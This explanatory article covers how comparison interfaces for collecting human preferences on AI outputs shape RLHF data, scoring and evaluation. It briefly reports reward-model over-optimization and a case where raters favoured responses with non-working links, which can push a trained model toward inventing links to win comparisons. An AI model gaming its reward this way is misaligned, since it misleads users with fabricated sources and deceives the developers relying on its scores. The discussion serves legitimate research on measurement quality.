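# Designing Interfaces That Ask People Which AI Output They Prefer

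## What preference data are and how an interface enters them

Preference data are records of which AI outputs people chose, ranked higher or rated higher. Usually a person types a request to a language model, sees two answers on a web page and clicks the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a model towards answers that people like and to find out whether people prefer one model to another. Participants are the people who give these preferences, whether they are paid workers, experts or ordinary chatbot users. Elicitation is the whole procedure of asking for a preference and recording it.

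Developers collect preference data because nobody has managed to write down exactly what makes an answer good. Lambert's (2026) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents the technique in its title (RLHF) as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

RLHF has three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like a given answer. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise its scores. Current training also has other stages, including reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer.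 Lambert places RLHF among the stages that deal with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to measure, where developers have little to guide them except people's reactions.

### One judgment, from prompt to number

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from several language models. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book. The prompt in the example is a question about who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL's answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. PRISM records GPT-4's answer as the preferred one.

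The training data include the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer, but not the reason for the choice. The participant may have known that Zuma had left office, liked a full sentence better than two words, or thought the advice to check a source sounded careful. Each of these reasons produces the same record. Lambert adds that the preferred answer need not be good, since the participant only found it better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

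Developers can use this record in two ways. To train a reward model, a developer gives it the prompt with each answer in turn and adjusts it until it tends to score preferred answers higher. To compare GPT-4 with the other model, a developer calculates GPT-4's win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which participants preferred its answer.

### The parts of a comparison screen

The best-known early interface is Anthropic's, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It was a chat page where paid online workers could ask for help with any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, the page showed two possible responses, from the same model or from two different ones. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from that response. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

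The page showed the conversation so far, with two possible responses below it. Participants were asked to choose the more helpful and honest response. In a second version, people trying to provoke bad behaviour were asked to choose the more harmful one. Participants could also use a scale to show how strongly they preferred their choice. Lambert describes the scale as having eight points and therefore no midpoint, so nobody could declare a tie. The page also had room for notes and a rating of the whole conversation.

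Before training the reward model, Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the participant had picked the weakest available preference strength, and treated all the others as either-or choices of equal weight. The data therefore excluded the slightest preferences and counted somewhat stronger ones as much as those the participant was certain about.

ChatGPT's two-answer prompt applies the same idea in a product. Lambert reproduces a case in which he asked ChatGPT a question of his own and got two answers from different test versions of the model, though he had not signed up to judge anything. The two answers were very close in content, and he uses the case to illustrate how noisy such data can be. Arena, a public website for comparing models, has a similar page but lets people call a tie.

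Even a sparse screen requires its designer to choose the question, the pair of outputs, their arrangement, the permitted answers and what happens after the click. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because researchers have not studied well how small changes to a page affect what people do. His example is that users may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast, even though they want their answer sooner.

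### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn clicks into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let output A have the score a and output B the score b. The probability that a participant chooses A is then

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Only the difference between the scores affects the probability of each choice. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward model's score means nothing on its own. If the difference is 1 in A's favour, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 1/1.37, so participants should choose A about 73% of the time.

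Developers fit a reward model by working backward from recorded choices to scores. They usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. For each recorded comparison, they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the participant's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training lowers the average penalty over all the comparisons.

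Win rates convert to the same scale as reward-model scores. Bai and colleagues report theirs as Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points.

| Difference in score | Share of participants who choose the higher-scoring output | Difference in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.28 | 57% | 49 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 70 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 348 |

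When the layout of a page affects people's choices, an analyst using the formula can mistake that effect for a difference in quality. Suppose that two systems are equally good, but the first system's answer always appears on the left and participants click the left answer 60% of the time. The formula has no term for position, so it can produce 60% only with a score difference of 0.41 (see the table), and the analyst will report that the first system is better by about 70 Elo points. Adding a term for the left side would not solve the problem, because the first system never appears on the right and the clicks therefore determine only the sum of its quality advantage and its position advantage.

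An effect of that size would matter. Bai and colleagues, who urge caution about the result, found that participants preferred their best model to professional writers about 57% of the time. That is a difference of 0.28 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which is smaller than the hypothetical bias toward the output on the left.

Randomly switching which side each output appears on fixes this particular case, but not a layout effect that depends on the output itself. If a narrow column makes long answers tiresome to read, they are tiresome on either side, and a reward model fitted to the clicks will give them lower scores. Those scores correctly predict what people click on that page, but they are a poor guide to what people would like on a wider one.

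The usual check on a reward model doesn't detect distortion caused by the interface. Bai and colleagues tested whether their reward models' score differences matched participants' choices in held-out comparisons. The match was very good for models trained only on helpfulness data, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmfulness data were slightly under-confident. This is decent evidence that the formula for turning score differences into predicted choices describes the clicks. But the held-out clicks came from the same interface as the training clicks, so any distortion from the page would be in both, and the match would look just as good.

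### What a participant does before clicking

Survey researchers have long faced this sort of problem, and they have a standard account of how people answer a question. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide it into four stages. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, apply these to reach a judgment, and use that judgment to choose one of the available responses. Earlier questions can influence every stage. It is harder to show that people go through four separate steps in that order, and the account is probably most useful for locating errors.

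In the South African example, the participant must first understand what "helpful and honest" means. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Anthropic largely left the meaning to participants' intuition. That may be one reason its researchers and participants agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, though the figure alone cannot show at which stage they began to disagree. Next, the participant must recall who holds the office. Someone who doesn't know must judge by what is on the page, such as length, tone and apparent confidence.

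To judge the answers, the participant then needs some way to weigh a short answer against a fuller one. Finally, they have to express their judgment using the buttons available. If the page has no tie option, a participant who finds the answers equally good will still pick one.

### Settled preferences, constructed preferences and non-attitudes

What people find when they search their memory varies widely. Sometimes they find a settled preference. A woman who has taken her coffee without sugar for twenty years can say so immediately, will give the same answer next month or if the waiter words the question differently, and drinks her coffee that way. Ghafouri and colleagues list much the same marks of a genuine preference: it is stable over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts behaviour, and fits with the person's related attitudes.

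In other cases people construct a preference when someone asks for it. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that this happens often, whereas economists had assumed that asking only reveals preferences people already have. In one experiment, participants chose between cleaner air and an upgraded computer, and also said how much money each improvement was worth to them. In 41% of cases, they chose the air but put the higher price on the computer. Slovic's explanation is that choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for clean air are nobler, whereas a question about money makes them think of market prices, which exist for computers but not for clean air.

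The classic demonstration used bets, and one version took place in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. Yet when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one.

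Economists disliked this finding and tried hard to discredit it. According to Slovic, David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts and designed a study to address them, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers did eliminate them in market-like settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This limits the finding but doesn't help designers of comparison screens much, because ordinary participants get no such training between one pair of answers and the next.

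A person may also have no preference at all. Someone who has never owned a car may well still tell you which of two engine oils is better, out of politeness or a wish not to look ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse called this a non-attitude, and Ghafouri and colleagues take his 1964 study of American voters as one of their starting points. Converse had answers from the same people to the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, when coin tosses would have given ten. The answers to the least stable question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, fitted almost perfectly a model in which a minority held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random.

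To check whether the questions were just badly written, Converse looked at people who had raised a topic themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that topic were much steadier. So the same question could work well for people who cared about the subject and yield almost no information from the rest.

The line between constructing a preference and having none is not sharp. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a later view, in which people hold a mixture of considerations about a topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Many unstable answers would then not be purely random. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and distinguish the two categories by the content being rated. If the content gives a person no basis for a preference, as with a chatbot's routine greeting, a strong rating is probably a non-attitude. If it raises several legitimate considerations,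 the rating is more likely a constructed preference, which still carries some information about what the person cares about.

The Bradley–Terry formula does not represent any of these distinctions. If half the participants have a settled preference for A and always choose it, while the other half have no opinion and click at random, A wins 75% of comparisons, which gives a score difference of 1.1. The score difference is also 1.1 if every participant leans mildly towards A and chooses it three times in four. Finding the people with opinions and listening to them would help a developer only in the first case, because in the second everyone has the same mild preference.

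Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard reading of preference data is still reasonable where participants share an understanding of the question, have stable views and answer through an interface that does not distort them. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. That seems right, because a reader who knows South African politics does not need to construct much of a view to reject Jacob Zuma as an answer. They worry about topics such as political neutrality, harm and emotional support, where participants are more likely to choose based on considerations the page supplies.

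### Training a model and evaluating one

Bai and colleagues used one interface both to collect training data and to compare models. In the model comparisons, participants chatted with two models at once, choosing between one response from each at every turn. The choices were used to compute win rates and were also added to the training data. Lambert notes that a commercial product may use a user's choice between two answers for training or only to compare models, depending on the application. The participant's task can be the same in both cases, but mistakes have different consequences.

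Mistakes in an evaluation make its results wrong but leave the models unchanged, so another team can repeat the comparison on a better page. Random clicking pulls win rates towards 50%. If a third of participants click at random, a true win rate of 73% shrinks to about 65%, and the developer needs more comparisons to be sure of the difference. A systematic effect is worse because it can make the weaker model appear better however many participants take part. Someone may then release that model or publish a false ranking.

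Training spreads biases that an interface introduces into preference data. The reward model scores outputs that no participant has seen, and the language model is trained to produce outputs with high scores. If clicks on a page favoured some irrelevant feature, the language model will tend to produce more of it. Random clicks are less dangerous because they mostly shrink the differences between scores without changing their order. Since the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. This limits how much the model can change but does not correct the bias in the reward.

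Bai and colleagues looked for this kind of failure by splitting their preference data in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as an independent check. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. This test is good at detecting quirks of a particular reward model, but it cannot reveal a bias that both halves of the data share, including any introduced by the interface used to collect them both.

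The same researchers mention one such bias. Participants often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, although the instructions had told them that lying isn't helpful. A reward model fitted to those choices will tend to give higher scores to answers with links, real or invented, and training on those scores can push a language model to invent more. If the developers then evaluate the new model with the same participants and the same interface, the invented links will help it win comparisons.

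## Deciding what the question asks and whose view it seeks

Before designing the screen, a designer has to decide what participants should judge by. Participants can say which answer they themselves prefer, apply a rubric (a list of criteria written by the developer), or estimate which answer most users would want. These tasks can all use the same page and buttons, and a bare question such as "Which response is better?" fits all three.

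*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of responses that divided participants. The user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response goes through a numbered list of factors, beginning with style, in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

Suppose that Maria, a participant, finds long lists tiresome. If the page asks which response she likes, she picks the short one. If she has to apply a rubric with two criteria, factual accuracy and staying on topic, both responses pass and she calls a tie. If she has to estimate what most users would want, she may reason that people who ask a chatbot about presents are hoping for ideas, and pick the long one. The same pair gets three different results, even though Maria's own views haven't changed.

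The choice of question also determines what counts as a mistake. Maria may be careless, but she can hardly be wrong about which response she likes. She can misapply a rubric, and the developer can catch this by checking her work. She can also be wrong about what users want, and the developer can find out by asking them. If users are available, there is little point in asking Maria to guess.

### Extension, evidence and authority

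Choosing what to ask participants raises the more basic question of why their judgment should matter to the developer at all. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three answers in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

Under the extension model, participants try to answer as the designers would, because the designers don't have time to judge every case. Designers who disagree with an answer can overrule it. Under the evidence model, participants know something the designers don't, such as the right dose of a medicine or what a community believes or prefers. Designers can still disagree, but it would be irrational for them to ignore the evidence. Under the authority model, participants have some right to settle the matter, as a small legislature would. The developer then has a reason to act on their decision even if it thinks the decision is wrong.

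Each model has consequences for the rest of the study:

| Model | Whom to select | Example of a question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | As noise; a majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | As a sign that someone is wrong; a majority vote is often defensible |
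| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As information; keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | As legitimate; settle it by a fair procedure |

A rubric written by the developer usually belongs to the extension model, and a question about what most users want belongs to the evidence model. A question that asks people for their own view is harder to classify. If the participants are a fair sample of users, their preferences are evidence about what users like. If the developer has also agreed to be bound by the result, the participants' choices are closer to votes, though the interface can be identical in both cases.

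Few preference datasets have much authority on this account. Coyne thinks it implausible that a single participant has any just by doing the job. For participants to have authority, they must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must agree to give them a say, which developers seldom do explicitly.

Coyne's main complaint is that developers mix the models without noticing. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They screened applicants accordingly, treating less than 75% agreement with their own judgments as a reason for rejection. Both the aim and the screening fit the extension model. But the researchers then instructed participants to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Participants could reasonably have applied OpenAI's standards, their own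 or the public's, and may well have differed in which they chose. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why participants in RLHF studies so often disagree, though he offers no test of this.

Screening participants by whether they agree with the designers would seriously distort a study of public opinion. If 30% of users dislike jokes in answers but the designers like them, the screening will tend to remove the users who dislike jokes, whose views the study was meant to find.

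Coyne recommends different models for different questions. He would have experts judge medical doses and would consult community standards on offensive language. For politically disputed questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election, he favours the authority model. He would leave tone largely to the developer, arguing that it has no correct answer and that the product belongs to the company. This last recommendation is the least convincing for a developer who wants to know what people like. Coyne allows that participants may know more than designers about customers' tastes, and for a commercial chatbot they probably usually do.

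### Collecting opinions and applying a rule

Coyne's argument is philosophical, and he calls for experiments on how much instructions change what participants do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports a useful one from before chatbots became popular. The paper distinguishes descriptive annotation, which collects participants' differing beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which participants apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Descriptive data can show how opinion varies, while prescriptive data can train a model to follow a policy. The paper argues that most dataset creators had not chosen between the two, so their data served neither purpose well.

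Prescriptive annotation is close to Coyne's extension model. Descriptive annotation covers any study that asks people for their own view, whether the developer treats the answers as evidence or as votes. Predicting what users want fits neither category neatly, because participants set their own beliefs aside but have no guideline to follow instead.

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

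- The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"
- The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines.
- The control group had the prescriptive group's question and a short definition of hate speech, but no further guidelines.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group. Percentage agreement was about 74%, 94% and 73%, respectively. The descriptive and control groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about.

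An official-sounding question and a short definition did not get people to apply a common standard, and they seem to have kept using their own. A developer who adds one sentence defining "helpful" should probably expect the same, although labelling hateful posts differs from comparing chatbot answers. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to change only the question, as in an experiment reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

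Detailed guidelines take a lot of work to write and always have gaps. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them, according to a whistleblower in 2021. High agreement doesn't show that a guideline is good, since people can apply a bad rule consistently. But guidelines do make disagreement useful to the developer, because it means either that someone has misapplied the guideline or that the guideline needs work. In descriptive data, a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and the developer can't tell which from kappa.

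### Community Alignment

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a large and unusually explicit attempt to collect people's own views. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe how and why they built it.

They first surveyed nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses to differ in values. For some prompts, these responses contrasted traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, with secular ones. For others, they contrasted economic and physical security with self-expression. The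 fourth response was the ordinary output of Llama 3.3, Meta's language model.

People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants' scores fell in the region the models covered.

The 41% comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every occasion on which someone chose the ordinary Llama response. Americans chose that response 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded it because it usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, so including it would have given one side two of the four options. That is reasonable, but people may also have chosen it because it was a better answer. When the researchers put these choices back, preferences shifted towards self-expression but remained varied.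 The finding that people differ therefore looks solid, but the exact percentage looks much less reliable.

For the dataset itself, participants again chose among four responses, in conversations of two to four turns. Either the researchers or the participants supplied the opening prompt. The researchers headed the instructions "Personal Opinion Only" and told participants not to consider what "the company or others might value", which rules out answering for the designers or predicting what users want. Participants were also to ignore news and social media, and to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests.

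Other parts of the design fit this aim. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so an analyst can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. The researchers removed more than 350 people for failing quality checks, but the checks measured attention and effort rather than agreement. One check showed participants four responses, only one of which was related to the prompt. In another, auditors graded participants' written explanations of their choices.

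People can express a view only if one of the responses on the page matches it. When the researchers drew four ordinary responses from a model, 60–80% of the sets had no response with traditional values, or none with security values. Asking Llama to write several responses with diverse values at once raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. In a separate test, models fine-tuned on these varied sets learned to express a chosen set of values far better than models fine-tuned on ordinary sets. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the test shows what a model can learn from the data, but not whether people were happier with the model.

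The dataset has limits as a survey of national opinion. The participants' demographics were far from the researchers' targets, though the dataset includes a balanced subset of 2,215 people. The instructions were in English in all five countries, which excluded people who spoke no English.

The instructions are also inconsistent. They ask for personal opinion only, but add that participants' input will help shape the future of AI-generated content. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites earlier research in which people who believed they were teaching a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted. Someone who enjoys flattery might vote against it for that reason. Both what people like and what they want AI to learn are worth knowing, but a designer who wants to know only what they like would do better to leave out the sentence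 about shaping the future.

Other researchers give the opposite instruction. For *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models suit particular online communities, three expert participants had to put aside personal bias and judge only by a written profile of the community.

### The same people judging the same answers twice

Participants may disagree because of the task, the particular answers or the people judging them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) investigated these possible causes in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by having the same data judged repeatedly. They took 720 prompts from Anthropic's published preference data, each with two responses, and recruited 33 graduate students. In one task, the students rated the quality of each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose the better one or neither. Every student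 did both tasks on the same items at different times. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

Students agreed with each other about equally in both tasks. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, kappa was 0.38 for the ratings and 0.40 for the direct choices. But a student's ratings implied the same result as their own direct choice only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the student favoured opposite responses in the two tasks, and in the remaining 28% they had a preference in one task and none in the other.

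Students mostly disagreed about different items in the two tasks. The correlation between the two patterns of disagreement was only 0.2, and the sets of most disputed items overlapped by about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the items, but they do not estimate the percentages of disagreement due to the task, the items and the people.

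They compared human annotators with language models, so their results cannot show how much depends on which humans a developer recruits. Pairs of models mostly agreed with each other more than the students did, but the items the models disputed most overlapped by less than 7% with those the students disputed most.

The conclusion about task design is plausible, but the experiment does not quite establish it. Only two students judged each item, and they did each task once. If much of their disagreement was random, the disputed items would have changed between rounds even if the task had stayed the same. Repeating the same task would have shown how much change to expect. The study does show that few of these items reliably divided people, and that a developer cannot assume ratings and choices measure the same thing.

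### One overall question or several

"Quality" is vague, and "helpful", the much more common term in RLHF, is little better. Coyne points out that helpfulness breaks down into at least correctness, coherence, complexity and length. People who agree about each of these can still disagree about how helpful a response is overall.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often people disagree about which response is better, using two datasets of responses to mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four people said which response in each pair they preferred. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response for overall helpfulness. After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that people disagreed in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

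They then read samples of the disputed pairs and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

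One ambiguous prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Which response is more helpful depends on what the user wanted, and the participants couldn't ask.

The researchers inferred these causes without questioning the participants, and their own labels agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Still, their examples make carelessness seem an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement. Standard reward models trained on these data favoured one response about as strongly in disputed pairs as in pairs where people agreed.

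A designer can ask about accuracy, tone, length and so on separately. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared this with asking for a single overall score. One group of online workers scored outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered ten yes-or-no questions about the same outputs, such as whether the output contained a factual error, repeated itself or refused a reasonable request. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

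Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written lowered it much less. Many people probably never noticed these errors, since finding a false date takes more work than noticing a refusal, though they may also have cared little about them. A developer who relies on the overall score will therefore learn much more about refusals than about accuracy.

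Separate questions only partly solve this. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although being shown with the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement less true. Apparently, once workers had decided that a response was bad, they found other faults in it.

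Tone had a similar effect. The researchers had models answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Compared with the researchers, workers missed factual errors, and they missed more when the response was assertive. So a separate question about accuracy will still partly measure how confident the response sounds, unless participants can check the facts. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, examples and knowledgeable participants would help.

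Many projects now combine separate questions with an overall judgment. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), participants rated each of two responses on five criteria, then ranked the two and explained the ranking in a sentence or two. They could check facts with a search engine. Rating the criteria first probably makes people more likely to consider them in the final choice, since people may construct preferences from whatever is on their minds. This helps if the developer wants a considered judgment by those criteria, but is less suitable for learning what ordinary users would pick, because they don't rate an answer on five criteria before deciding whether they like it.

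Separate ratings also have to be combined. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes doing this with a fixed order of importance. Participants ranked four responses by two primary criteria and used others, including fluency, safety and length, only to separate responses that were similarly helpful. Coyne would go further and collect each kind of judgment from different people, with experts judging accuracy and a sample of the public judging offensiveness. He concedes that someone must then decide how much each judgment counts. A single overall question leaves that decision to each participant, and the developer sees only which response they chose.

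## Choosing how answers are given: pairs, ratings, rankings and ties

Suppose a developer wants to know which of four AI-written wedding toasts is best overall. Participants could compare the toasts two at a time, score each one out of five, rank all four, or pick only the best and the worst. These formats require different amounts of work and give the developer different information.

| Format | Judgments needed for four responses | What the developer learns |
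|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two | 6 | Which response wins each pair |
| Choice between two, with ties | 6 | The same, and which pairs the participant finds equal |
| Choice with strength of preference | 6 | Which response wins each pair, and how clearly |
| Separate ratings | 4 | How good each response seems on a fixed scale |
| Full ranking | 1 long one | The winner of all six pairs |
| Best and worst | 1 shorter one | The winner of five of the six pairs |
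| Comparison of groups | 1 or more | Which group is better as a whole |

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses. Ten responses make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, but scoring twenty responses takes only twenty ratings. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a tool for checking AI outputs, lists this among the drawbacks of pairs. A developer comparing whole systems can skip many of the pairs, because the Bradley–Terry formula can put two systems on one scale without comparing them directly if both have been compared with a third.

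Participants who compare pairs don't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means, and their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula without conversion. But these choices don't show whether the winner is any good, whereas ratings of 1 and 2 would show the developer that neither output is fit to use. Ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs-up button, are therefore more useful for deciding whether a model is ready for release.

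Ashktorab and colleagues had 15 data scientists and engineers write criteria for an AI judge and check its verdicts, with the judge both scoring outputs separately and comparing them in pairs. The participants preferred separate scores when they wanted clarity and control over individual outputs, and pairs when the criteria were subtle or subjective. Because the AI did the judging, these preferences are only a rough guide to what suits people who judge outputs themselves.

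### When ratings and choices conflict

A developer can convert ratings into choices by counting the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. If people were consistent, the choice of format would be mostly a matter of convenience. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this consistency on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. Thirteen online workers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw them in pairs and chose the better one or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers.

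| | Choice: equal | Choice: first response | Choice: second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First response rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second response rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs (the table's diagonal). Most conflicts were mild. In about 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and the formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. But if the ratings and choices had been unrelated, they would still have matched for about 33% of pairs, given how often each result occurred. Corrected for chance, their agreement was very low, with a kappa of about 0.11.

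Different people used the two formats, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. That is probably not the main cause, because the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study did both tasks and contradicted their own ratings outright nearly as often. Bansal and colleagues did not have the same people rate the same responses again, so random error is harder to rule out.

The pairs on which ratings and choices conflicted were closer in quality than the others, so random error and small differences in attention would both affect them most. Bansal and colleagues favour attention as the explanation. In one pair, people choosing between the responses liked the dense one and found the other dull, while people rating the dense response marked it down for being dense and ignoring the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people rate dense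 responses higher and favour accuracy when choosing. People may well attend to different things when rating and when choosing, but these examples don't show which.

The researchers also collected scores from 1 to 7 for 500 pairs, with the two responses in each pair shown side by side. These scores conflicted with the one-at-a-time ratings for 58% of pairs, even though the scale was the same. Seeing the alternative may therefore matter as much as whether people score responses or choose between them.

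Ratings and choices can also agree. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared ordinary chatbot answers with answers written to address what a user implied as well as what they said. The second kind got better ratings, and new participants preferred it in 67.6% of 290 forced choices. The researchers picked these pairs after seeing the ratings, so the result shows that an advantage in ratings can carry over to forced choices, but not how often it does.

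### Choices between equally rated responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a much closer match. Their participants rated two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the preference. This is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' result, because someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to pick the second. Wang and colleagues also averaged several people's answers, which removes some of the noise.

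Participants consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices can distinguish between responses that get the same score on a five-point scale. That makes sense, since two toasts can both deserve a 3 even if one is a little funnier.

But some of these consistent preferences could be luck. The page had no button for "equally good", three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three most similar answers. If nobody had a preference and everyone picked one of the two "slightly better" options at random, three people out of three would agree a quarter of the time, and at least three out of four would agree five times in eight. So a developer can't tell from the 45.5% how many equally rated pairs differ in a way people can see.

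An experiment with an AI judge avoids this problem because it had a reference answer to check against. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses separately from 0 to 100, and about two-thirds of pairs tied. GPT-5 then compared pairs directly. On 3,662 pairs that had tied although the reference favoured one response, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. People use scales differently from GPT-5, but this is fairly good evidence that a judge can give two responses the same score and still be able to tell them apart.

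### How the evaluation format can change the result

Bansal and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer trains on one format and evaluates in another. They had too few human judgments for training, so they collected ratings and choices from GPT-3.5 and trained a reward model on each. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B generated 64 candidate responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human workers then used both formats to compare the selected responses with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

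When workers made choices, a randomly selected Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. Selection by the ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the choice-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When workers gave ratings instead, the advantage of the choice-trained model disappeared:

| Evaluation format | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on choices |
|---|---|---|
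| Choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

A reward model learns to favor the features that tend to win in its training format. If dense text does better when people choose between responses than when they rate them, a reward model trained on choices will pick dense responses. Evaluators who also make choices will tend to like those responses, while evaluators who give ratings will like them less. The system therefore does best when it is evaluated in the same format it was trained on.

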